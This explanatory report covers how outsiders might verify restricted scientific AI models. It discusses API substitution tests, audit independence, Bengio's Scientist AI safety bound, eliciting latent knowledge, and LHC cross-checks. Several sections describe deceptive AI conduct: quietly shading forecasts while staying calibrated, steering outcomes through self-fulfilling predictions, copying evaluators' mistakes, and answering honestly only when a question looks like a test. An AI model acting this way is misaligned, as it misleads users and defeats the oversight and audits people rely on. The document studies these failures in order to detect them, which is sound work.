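*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. Replies from the genuine model should score near zero, and few should score above 3. The auditor counts those that do and compares the number with what honest services produce.

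Honest services also differ in harmless ways. Many set the *temperature*, which controls how random the replies are, without disclosing it. The test therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero, so that only individual odd replies stand out.

An audit costs less than $0.16 in queries and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a service replaced one reply in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the test never detected it. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings. Even when that release supplied a quarter of the replies, the test detected it only 7% of the time. This is worrying for scientists because an unannounced version change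 is probably the most likely substitution in a restricted model.

Cai and colleagues also found that a classifier could tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time but did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a compressed copy of itself. They also found that a provider can recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing token probabilities gives stronger evidence, but several providers did not reveal them in March 2025.

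Restricted models pose a more serious problem. *API-TAIL* and the earlier test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both require the auditor to run the advertised model, which outsiders can't do without the weights. A trusted agency could collect a few thousand replies from the genuine model at the developer's offices and publish them for comparison. Approved users could also save the replies to a fixed set of prompts on the day of an experiment and send the same prompts later. A difference would show that something had changed, but not which version the experiment should have used.

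### Checking the answer instead of the computation

Secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and substitution tests all provide evidence about which computation ran, but they don't show that its answer is true. If a developer trained its model on mislabeled protein-binding data and the model picks the wrong protein, a valid proof will show only that the model produced that answer.

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues consider a client who pays a company to train a model. Cryptography can show that the company ran the agreed program, but the data may have been skewed, and even good data and a correct program can produce a poor model. They ask whether the company can instead prove to a client with much less data that the model is good.

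An auditor can easily estimate a closed model's error rate. Getting within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes at most 738 random cases, however large the model is. If the error rate is 1%, that may be enough to judge the model. But if it is 15%, the auditor can't tell whether the model is excellent for a hard problem or poor for an easy one. Answering that seems to require finding the best possible model, which the client wanted to avoid.

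Goldwasser and colleagues show how a developer can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Suppose the developer offers a rule that patients respond to a drug above a certain dose, and the rule is wrong for 15% of patients. The developer then points out that 10% of all patients took less than 20 milligrams and responded, while another 10% took more than 30 milligrams and did not respond.

No cutoff can get both groups right. A cutoff low enough to predict a response for anyone in the first group also predicts one for everyone in the second, and all of those second-group predictions are wrong. A higher cutoff is wrong about everyone in the first group. Every cutoff therefore fails for at least 10% of patients, so the developer's 15% error rate is within five percentage points of the best any cutoff could achieve. The auditor only has to confirm the sizes of the two groups from a modest random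 sample.

Checking takes fewer samples than learning, and the difference grows with the complexity of the rule. For a rule made up of *d* separate cutoffs, learning takes a number of samples roughly proportional to *d*, while checking takes a number roughly proportional to √*d*. With 10,000 cutoffs, checking needs about a hundredth as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, the auditor gets a looser guarantee, that the error is at most about twice the best possible.

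In another method, the developer can choose which experiments to run, while the auditor has only random observations. The auditor asks the developer for experimental results and includes some requests whose answers it already knows. A developer that invents data can't tell which answers the auditor will check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a family of rules for which checking takes about as many samples as learning, so the advantage is not universal. Their positive results concern families with a simple mathematical structure, which a large language model lacks. *Refereed Learning* (2025) addresses how to judge an opaque model without knowing how its developer trained it. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) continues the work on checking with less data, but makes the simplifying assumption that the honest developer has a complete description of where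 the inputs come from. Few laboratories have such a description, so the method is probably some way from routine use.

### Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

A rerun or an inspection is only as credible as the person who carries it out, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to confidential material under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. A developer can therefore influence what the auditor examines, when the work happens and what gets published.

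Payment adds to the problem because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for other ways of paying auditors and for a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Under their proposal, developers could correct factual errors but not shape the conclusions. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in the field's growth, although the proposed rules would also constrain them.

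An audit report can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each report state the conditions under which its findings hold. Announcing every audit in a public register before the work begins would also help, because readers would notice if a report never appeared.

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

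The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three fear that how OpenAI has communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

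Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, even if the recipient is an auditor. But the dispute could affect later audits whichever account is true, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. The auditor may never learn what they left out. An audit contract could reduce this risk by stating which staff may speak freely and what they may share.

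A public authority doesn't need the developer to hire it. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would let the Commission demand access that a private auditor has to negotiate.

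The European Commission's powers to evaluate models under the EU AI Act may help less with scientific claims. A specialized model that only predicts protein structures might not count as general-purpose, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption also covers models that a company is still testing internally. The Commission's job is to enforce the Act, so even a thorough evaluation might never test whether the model's chemistry results are correct.

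## Can outsiders confirm that a scientific AI is non-agentic and honest?

Forecasting tests and audits can show how often a model is right. Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to report its estimates honestly and to have no goals that could distort them. Outsiders need other evidence for these two properties, because a model can have an excellent record without either.

### Four claims about a model

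| Claim | What it means | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Its answers are usually right, or close | New cases with known outcomes |
| Calibrated | Its probabilities match how often things happen | A few hundred settled forecasts |
| Honest | It reports the estimate that its own computation supports | A comparison between its answers and what it has learned internally |
| Non-agentic | It does not select answers for their effects on the world | Evidence about how the developer trained it |

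A model can meet some of these standards and fail others. A model trained on mislabeled samples can be honest but wrong. A model that always gives the answer experts would give is non-agentic, but it is dishonest whenever it has information that the experts lack.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) separates honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model rates most probable. The paper's example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes and overrules a correct call. This referee is honest too, despite having all the information needed to get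 the call right.

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the AI is dishonest. Correct answers are better evidence of its honesty, but only on questions that somebody can check.

### How a calibrated model could still mislead

Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 10,000 experimental drugs will damage the liver, and it gives 2,000 of them a 10% chance. For 20 of these, all from one company, the model's internal estimate is 30%, but it reports 10%. If the internal estimates are right, about 204 of the 2,000 drugs will prove harmful instead of 200. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 13, so the calibration table won't reveal the difference. The average Brier score across all 10,000 drugs gets worse by only 0.00008.

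A skeptic who tested those 20 drugs separately would expect two to be harmful and would find about six. Failing the model if five or more were harmful would catch the shading 76% of the time and wrongly fail a calibrated model 4% of the time. But the skeptic has to pick the right 20 drugs before seeing the results. Even picking the right ones doesn't help if the company abandons them or the damage takes thirty years to appear.

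The skeptic also can't tell from the numbers why the forecasts were too low. The developer may have told the model to favor the company, or training may have rewarded answers that pleased customers. Or the company may have published misleading data, so that the model's internal estimates were also 10%. In that case the model would be honest, but the table would look the same.

A forecaster can steer events while staying perfectly calibrated. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The forecast influences the next step, so that any probability announced between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A forecaster with a target of 50 could announce a 75% chance of a step up whenever the number was below 50, and a 25% chance whenever it was above. Every forecast would be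 calibrated, and the number would drift to 50 and stay near it.

### Training a model without rewarding its effects

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traces unwanted goals to how developers train current models. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then reward them for completing tasks and for giving answers that human raters approve of, which can favor flattery over truth. Bengio uses "goal" as shorthand, as people do when they say a plant seeks sunlight. The argument concerns a model's training and outputs, and doesn't require the model to have experiences.

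The 2026 design for Scientist AI tries to remove both sources of goals. It has three stages.

1. Software labels the training data. It records direct measurements, computer outputs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim that somebody made. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.
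2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate probabilities from these data. Whenever a source asserts something, the Predictor has to consider whether the assertion is true as one possible explanation of why the source made it.
3. Ordinary software, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm as a guardrail.

The Predictor's target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability reached by starting with a broad range of possible explanations, favoring simple ones, and updating on all the data. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates this target and its answers don't depend on the effects they would have. Friedl and colleagues instead define honesty by comparing an answer with the model's own beliefs, but an honest answer can be wrong under either definition.

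Training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor may learn to forecast those effects, but the developer may not compare two versions and keep the one whose forecasts led to better outcomes. If people later observe what a forecast caused, they can add that observation to the data for a new training run, like any other fact.

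The formal version of this rule uses symmetry. If two futures are equally likely at the outset, swapping them should make no difference to the training. In the moving-number example, up and down are interchangeable. A predictor that respects this symmetry can't steer the number toward 50, because any pull toward 50 would come with an equal pull toward −50. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't rule out steering toward 0, which is its own mirror image. They require symmetry of the training process, not of each predictor, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

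When a forecast can make itself come true, as in the earlier example of a bank's collapse, more than one forecast may be correct. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), Scientist AI has the Scaffold, not the Predictor, choose among them. The developer has to write down the criteria for choosing in advance and open them to audit. This helps outsiders because they can check software with written rules much more easily than a neural network.

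Nobody can yet test a finished Scientist AI. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build it, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The argument also doesn't apply to current restricted models. The Predictor, as Bengio and colleagues specify it, doesn't start from an existing language model, whereas GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did.

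### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is very unlikely. The designers first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem is

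chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms depend on the *loss*, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the honest target. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

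Before training, dangerous predictors make up at most R_shell of each band. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and therefore also on average across all bands.

The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small. The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training doesn't reward predictors for being dangerous, so it could favor dangerous ones only if danger happened to correlate with something it does reward. The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that all support the same harmful plan, and few random predictors would make such a set of errors.

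The safety case also assumes that nobody chose the data or the initial probabilities to make the honest target itself harmful. It further assumes that the guardrail is adequate when the Predictor is perfectly honest. This isn't guaranteed, because many individually acceptable answers could together cause harm. The theorem measures danger by the honest target's own probabilities, so if the data give no hint of a hazard, a predictor that overlooks it doesn't count as dangerous.

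LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems that use the Predictor as a component.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that doesn't assume C_bad is small. As computing power increases, the Predictor approaches the honest target, so in the limit the whole system is as safe as that target. But any model a developer releases will fall short of that limit.

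### One hundred users and one hundred turns

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity of dangerous predictors with a mental-health chatbot that uses the Predictor as its guardrail. For the chatbot to severely damage the mental health of 100 initially healthy users, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 safety-critical turns of conversation with each user, or 10,000 turns in all. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a loss band would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

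That number depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose one predictor in a million has a single fault that makes it underestimate the risk to vulnerable users in general. That predictor would make all 10,000 errors together, so R_shell would be at least one in a million however many users and turns the example included. Such faults are quite plausible, because neural networks tend to make similar errors on similar inputs.

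Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, because R_shell is the actual share of dangerous predictors, whatever the correlations. They also argue that a broad fault would increase the loss and so tend to move the predictor to a different band. They require training to give substantial weight to safety questions so that such faults show up in the loss. But they acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common than they estimate if harmful errors barely affect the loss. Whether harmful errors are of this kind is an empirical question, and it matters far more than the exponent in the example.

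The bound is also less useful for science than for preventing a takeover, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single slightly distorted forecast from a model could mislead a drug company, and the example assumes that 1% of predictors would make any given error of this kind. A journal editor who wants to know whether one published forecast is honest therefore learns little from the theorem, even if all its assumptions hold.

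### What queries can and cannot reveal

Outsiders with black-box access could test some of the assumptions behind Scientist AI's accuracy. Bengio and colleagues suggest pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as "Is this compound toxic?" and "Would a toxicologist write that this compound is toxic?" If the Predictor gave the same answer to both when toxicologists were known to be wrong, it would probably be imitating people. Testers could also rephrase or translate a question and check that the answer doesn't change.

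In small artificial problems, outsiders can calculate the probabilities an honest model should report. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares language models' probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer, runs consistency checks, and tests whether departures from the Bayesian answer lead to worse choices of experiment. Outsiders could run the same tests on a restricted model without seeing its weights. A failure would show that the model departs from the Bayesian answer, but a pass would be less informative, because the worry is about answers with large consequences and nothing is at stake in an artificial problem.

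Queries reveal much less about consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues write that this requirement is difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior. To expose a violation, a tester would have to find two interchangeable futures and show that the model treats them differently. The symmetry is obvious in the moving-number example, but it is hard to think of an exact mirror image of a drug trial. They propose building the property into the training objective, so an outsider would have to inspect the training rather than the finished model.

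No one can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, but Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could show that they are too large. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, sort them into bands by loss, and try to provoke dangerous behavior in each predictor. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

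The theorem is about how often a training process produces dangerous predictors, so this experiment requires many training runs. Access to one finished model is not enough, even if it includes the weights. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of training runs produce a dangerous predictor, researchers would need 299 runs without one. To get below one in a million, they would need about three million. They would also have to be able to recognize a dangerous predictor. No outsider could afford this many runs with a large model, and the developer probably couldn't either. Researchers could run the experiment with small models, but dangerous predictors might be more or less common among large ones.

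R_shell is also hard to measure because it concerns predictors with random weights. An untrained network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers could create millions of untrained networks without getting one in the low-loss bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest using physicists' methods for estimating how common rare states are, but haven't yet tried this for a specific harm.

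### Eliciting latent knowledge

A Brier score rewards honest probabilities when somebody eventually learns the outcome. But people may most want a model's help with questions they can't check. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the name *eliciting latent knowledge* for the problem of training a model to report what it has learned even when nobody can tell whether the report is right.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Human engineers label the training examples, and every label is right. The model can get a perfect score either by learning to recognize correct code or by learning to predict what the engineers would say. The two approaches give different results only on code with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice, and the engineers can't label faults they don't notice. Friedl and colleagues call a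 model that learns to predict the engineers' answers an *evaluation simulator*.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model becomes an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns a higher score than honesty. They also prove that if the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, and no training method based only on the model's behavior can rule this out with certainty. They say that both results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI.

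The theorems rely on several assumptions. The developers and the model must describe the world with the same variables, and every question must refer clearly to one of those variables. A fully capable model does as well as possible in every situation, which no real model does. The result about patterned mistakes also assumes that answers affect nothing except the model's score, so it doesn't cover self-fulfilling forecasts. The result about perfect evaluators assumes that training doesn't favor one model over another when both perform equally well in training.

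That last assumption might not hold for Scientist AI, because its training is supposed to favor simple explanations. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain what many people wrote about it. A model that only imitated people would have to account for each statement separately, so training would favor a model that learned the fact. This is plausible for most of chemistry. It is less convincing when a whole field shares the same mistake, because "everyone repeats the textbook" is a simple explanation too. Bengio and colleagues treat their claim as an assumption that researchers still have to test.

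The impossibility result is compatible with the safety bound. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce a dishonest model but don't estimate how often, while Bengio and colleagues try to show that a dangerous model is very rare. But they define the bad outcome differently, so an evaluation simulator that repeats experts' mistakes about enzymes might be dishonest without ever counting as dangerous.

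Bengio and colleagues agree that they haven't fully solved the problem, since a network could contain knowledge that it never expresses in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same approach, Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a complete solution. He argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is confident. That would be useful to someone checking a scientific result, but the mathematical version guarantees only that unjustified confidence becomes very rare with enough computing power, not that a particular confident answer is justified.

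### Models that recognize a test

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have found some models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behavior. Suppose a model gives honest forecasts when a question looks like part of a benchmark but skews them when it seems to come from a hospital. An auditor who asks 10,000 benchmark questions will measure precisely how the model behaves on benchmarks, but asking another 10,000 won't reveal the skewed forecasts.

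A test that looks the same as ordinary use would help more. Approved users of a restricted model could save the forecasts they receive in their normal work and pool them once the outcomes are known. The model could not detect which questions would later be scored. Users could do this without the developer's cooperation unless its terms of use forbid it. There would still be few highly consequential questions.

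Bengio and colleagues reply that training would not favor such behavior, because it never rewards the Predictor for being approved or deployed. Answering differently under test would also require many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. They design the Predictor to keep no memory between queries, so it couldn't carry out a plan that depended on remembering earlier ones.

Outsiders could check part of this by repeating saved prompts, as they would to detect a substituted model. Bengio and colleagues specify in their 2025 proposal that identical queries should give identical results, so a difference too large for random sampling to explain would mean that the developer had changed the model or that something had carried over between queries. But a model without memory could still recognize a test from the wording of the question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden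 agent might work out its situation this way, and suggest not mentioning the AI in the question.

The same proposal describes asking for a forecast in a hypothetical world where nobody ever sees the answer, which suggests another check. The model should give the same probability whether it is told that the answer will be published or deleted, because whether an enzyme survives heating to 60°C, for example, doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. A difference would be a warning sign, but agreement would prove little, since a model that distorted both answers equally would also pass.

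### What interpretability can add

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a neural network's internal computations represent. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result concerns training that depends only on behavior, so a method that used a model's internal computations might avoid it. They suggest researching such methods but warn that a model may not have beliefs in a form that people can interpret.

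Interpretability is probably better at exposing dishonesty than at ruling it out. Suppose researchers found an internal signal that was strong when a prompt looked like a test, and changing that signal changed the model's forecast of liver damage. That would be strong evidence that the model was dishonest. Finding no such signal would be much weaker evidence that it was honest, because researchers can interpret only parts of a large network.

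Scientist AI's explanations are supposed to make this easier. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question, the Predictor gives each one a probability, and combining these gives the final answer. For one of the shaded drugs, the explanation might be that the liver turns the drug into a toxic substance. Suppose the Predictor gives that a 50% chance, and puts the chance of liver damage at 55% if the liver does this and 5% if it doesn't. The answer should then be 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 5% = 30%, so a reported 10% would be inconsistent with the Predictor's own probabilities.

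To hide the shading, the model would have to change at least one of the other numbers too, and a chemist might be able to test that number in a week. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a misleading explanation that looks plausible at every step would have to make its probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. They accept that a hidden process in the weights could still produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety, but they argue that it would need the kind of coordinated errors that are rare according to their theorem. Their answer is therefore only as strong as the case that C_bad and R_shell are small.

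An outsider can do this arithmetic only if the developer releases the explanations. If the developer withholds them because it considers them commercially valuable, Scientist AI loses its main advantage for outside checking.

### Evidence about training

Since consequence-invariance is a property of training, records of the training run are the most direct evidence for it. An auditor would want to read the code that calculates the loss, the rule for choosing which version of the model to keep, and a list of the data. A reward for user approval, for example, would be visible in the code. Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing whether information available during training, such as how the weights are changing direction, can predict which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous. If it can, C_bad may be large. Only someone with detailed records of many training runs could perform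 this test.

The auditor would also need to know that the records were genuine. The cryptographic proofs in the previous section show which model gave an answer, but not how the developer trained it. In principle, a developer could prove every step of training in the same way. But producing such proofs is slow even for a single answer, and training a large model takes far more computation than answering a question.

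Spot checks would take less computation. The developer could save the weights at regular intervals during training and publish a commitment to each copy as it was saved. The auditor would then pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If the developer had added a forbidden reward in 5% of the intervals, checking 59 randomly chosen intervals would have a 95% chance of catching it. Random checks could easily miss a brief change at the end of training, so the auditor should always check the last interval and confirm that its final weights match the released model.

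Even a complete and genuine log covers only one run. A developer could train ten models, see which one customers liked best, and release it with a log that showed nothing wrong. That would be selection by consequences, which violates the theorem's conditions. Outsiders could detect it only if the developer registered every run before it started and explained why the other models were abandoned.

The same thing can happen gradually without anyone intending it. A company that sells a scientific model tends to keep the versions that bring in revenue and change the ones that users complain about. If users complain most about pessimistic forecasts for their own drugs, later versions may become more optimistic, even if the training code never refers to drug companies. Bengio and colleagues' rule also forbids this, because deployment results may not influence which future predictors the developer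 selects. But the rule would be hard for a business to follow and harder for an auditor to verify, since the evidence would be in sales meetings as much as in code.

Outsiders would also have to check what the developer built around the Predictor. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the 2025 case for non-agency covers only the bare predictor, even though, according to the proposal itself, surrounding software can easily add goals. The model can't rule out such software, so outsiders would be relying on the developer's promise to leave it out. Bengio and colleagues largely agree. They limit the 2026 theorem to the Predictor, require audited criteria for the Scaffold's choices, and leave the safety of agentic systems to later work.

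*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with partly independent controls and independent verification, so that safety doesn't rest on the Predictor alone. A laboratory can verify claims about the world whether or not the model is honest.

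## How do physicists check results from an instrument nobody else has?

Some claims can be tested at only one laboratory. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, sends protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometer ring and collides them at higher energies than any other machine can reach. No other laboratory can repeat its results without building another collider. Physicists therefore put more than one detector on the ring. Two of them, ATLAS and CMS, look for the same particles, and each belongs to a separate collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists.

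Outsiders can't go back to the original collisions either. Junk and Lyons explain in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) that about a billion collisions a second occur inside each detector, but it can record only about 1,000 of them. Fast electronics and software pick out the most interesting ones, and the rest are lost for good.

### How ATLAS and CMS differ

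Both detectors surround the collision point with layers that track particles and measure their energy, but they use different technology.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | A 2-tesla coil around the inner tracker, and separate ring-shaped magnets farther out for muons | One 3.8-tesla coil, 6 meters across, around the tracker and the energy detectors |
| Energy of photons and electrons | Layers of lead in liquid argon | About 76,000 lead tungstate crystals |
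| Energy of protons, pions and similar particles | Mainly steel and plastic tiles that emit light | Brass and a material that emits light |

These differences make it less likely that the same fault will affect both experiments. CMS has to correct for changes in the transparency of its crystals, and a mistake in that correction would distort its measured photon energies. ATLAS has no such crystals, so that mistake could not affect its results. Junk and Lyons add that different designs protect against one technology working badly, which two identical detectors would not do.

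Each collaboration analyzes its own data with its own software and keeps its results confidential until it is ready to present them. The two don't share a statistics committee, because physicists worry that a rival might try to make their result look less precise by advising them to be too cautious.

Both also use *blind analysis*, which means fixing the method before seeing the result. A team looking for a new particle decides which collisions to count by using simulations and *control samples*, real collisions in which the particle should be rare or absent. It examines the *signal region*, where the particle would show up, only after making that decision. When a team measures a quantity such as a mass, the software can add a secret number to the result and remove it once the analysis is final.

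In 1981 physicists at Stanford reported possible signs of free quarks, which according to theory exist only inside larger particles. They levitated small niobium balls and measured their electric charge. Of 39 measurements, 14 gave the fractional charge of a quark. But the physicists had chosen which runs to accept and which corrections to apply while looking at the results. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested having the computer add a random number to each charge until they had made all these choices. According to Junk and Lyons, the Stanford group published no further results from the experiment.

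### What ATLAS and CMS share

The two collaborations still have a good deal in common, and each shared element could lead both of them to the same error.

| What they share | An error both could make |
|---|---|
| The LHC's beams | Assuming the wrong collision energy |
| Theoretical calculations, including how a proton's parts share its momentum | Expecting too many or too few ordinary collisions of some kind |
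| Simulation programs such as Pythia, Sherpa and Geant4 | Misjudging what a collision produces or how a detector responds |
| The known mass of the Z boson, which both use to calibrate energies | Getting energies wrong in the same direction |
| Statistical methods, which they developed together for the Higgs search | Overstating the strength of the evidence |

Physicists can catch some of these errors by checking simulations against real collisions that produce well-understood particles. They can also rely less on simulation. When they look for a new particle, they often estimate the number of ordinary collisions by fitting a smooth curve to the data. But Junk and Lyons warn that two results may share errors even when the data, the equipment and the teams are independent.

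### The Higgs boson

Physicists had been looking for the Higgs boson for decades. Theory predicted how often it should appear at any given mass, but not what its mass was. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, sometimes into two photons. Physicists can use the photons' energies and directions to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. If a new particle exists, the data contain extra collisions near one mass, which look like a bump on a graph.

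Physicists measure the strength of a bump in standard deviations, or *sigma*. The higher the number, the less often ordinary collisions would produce such a bump by chance. By convention, a discovery requires 5 sigma, a level that ordinary collisions would reach by chance about 1 time in 3.5 million.

In their 2011 data, ATLAS and CMS found bumps of only 2.9 and 3.1 sigma, between 124 and 126 GeV. (The GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.) Both then prepared their analyses of the 2012 data blind. In July 2012, ATLAS reported evidence of 5.9 sigma at a mass of 126.0 GeV in *Observation of a New Particle* (2012). CMS reported 5.0 sigma at 125.3 GeV in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). Each mass was uncertain by about 0.6 GeV, so they agreed.

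The bump was also about the right size for a Higgs boson of that mass, which should have given CMS about 5.8 sigma. The CDF and D0 experiments at another collider, the Tevatron near Chicago, had together found an excess of 2.8 sigma at 125 GeV, which supported the result but would have been weak evidence on its own. The CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* gives a more recent measurement of the mass, 125.065 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.088 GeV.

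### The bump at 750 GeV

In December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations both reported an excess of photon pairs with a combined mass near 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Physicists had been expecting the Higgs, but not a particle at this mass.

Physicists judge such a bump by two kinds of significance. *Local significance* measures how unlikely it is that a bump that strong would appear by chance at that particular mass. *Global significance* measures how unlikely it is that one would appear by chance anywhere in the range they searched. Global significance is lower because searching more masses makes a chance bump more likely, just as a laboratory that tests forty useless genes will probably find one that appears to work.

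ATLAS worked out the global figure by simulating many data sets that contained only ordinary collisions (*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, 2016). In each one, it looked for the strongest bump, narrow or broad, at any mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV. It then counted how often that bump was at least as strong as the one in the real data. CMS gives its own figures in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), which includes data from 2012.

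| | Local significance | Probability by chance | Global significance | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 sigma | 1 in 21,000 | 2.1 sigma | 1 in 56 |
| CMS | 3.4 sigma | 1 in 3,000 | 1.6 sigma | 1 in 18 |

The ATLAS correction is as large as if the collaboration had looked in about 370 separate places. Even the global significance covers only one search, and each collaboration runs many. According to *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016), a truly global significance, covering all of them, is hard or impossible to estimate.

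Theorists were excited because both experiments had a bump at the same mass. Once one experiment has found a bump at 750 GeV, the other needs to be checked only at that mass, so its local significance needs little correction. The theory paper *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) combined the two results and called them strong evidence for new physics. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, reports about 500 publications on the supposed particle.

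Fowlie thinks physicists read too much into such probabilities, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a physicist gave a new particle in this range a 1% chance before seeing any data. By a standard bound, a result with probability *p* can multiply the odds of "no particle" by no less than −*e* × *p* × ln *p*. After ATLAS's 1 in 56, the physicist should still think there is at least a 95% chance that the bump is a fluke. CMS's 2015 data had a local significance of 2.9 sigma, which, counted in full, would lower that minimum to about 38%, so a fluke was still quite plausible. The bumps also didn't match perfectly. ATLAS's looked broad, and if the particle was narrow, as the CMS data suggested, ATLAS's local significance fell to 2.9 sigma.

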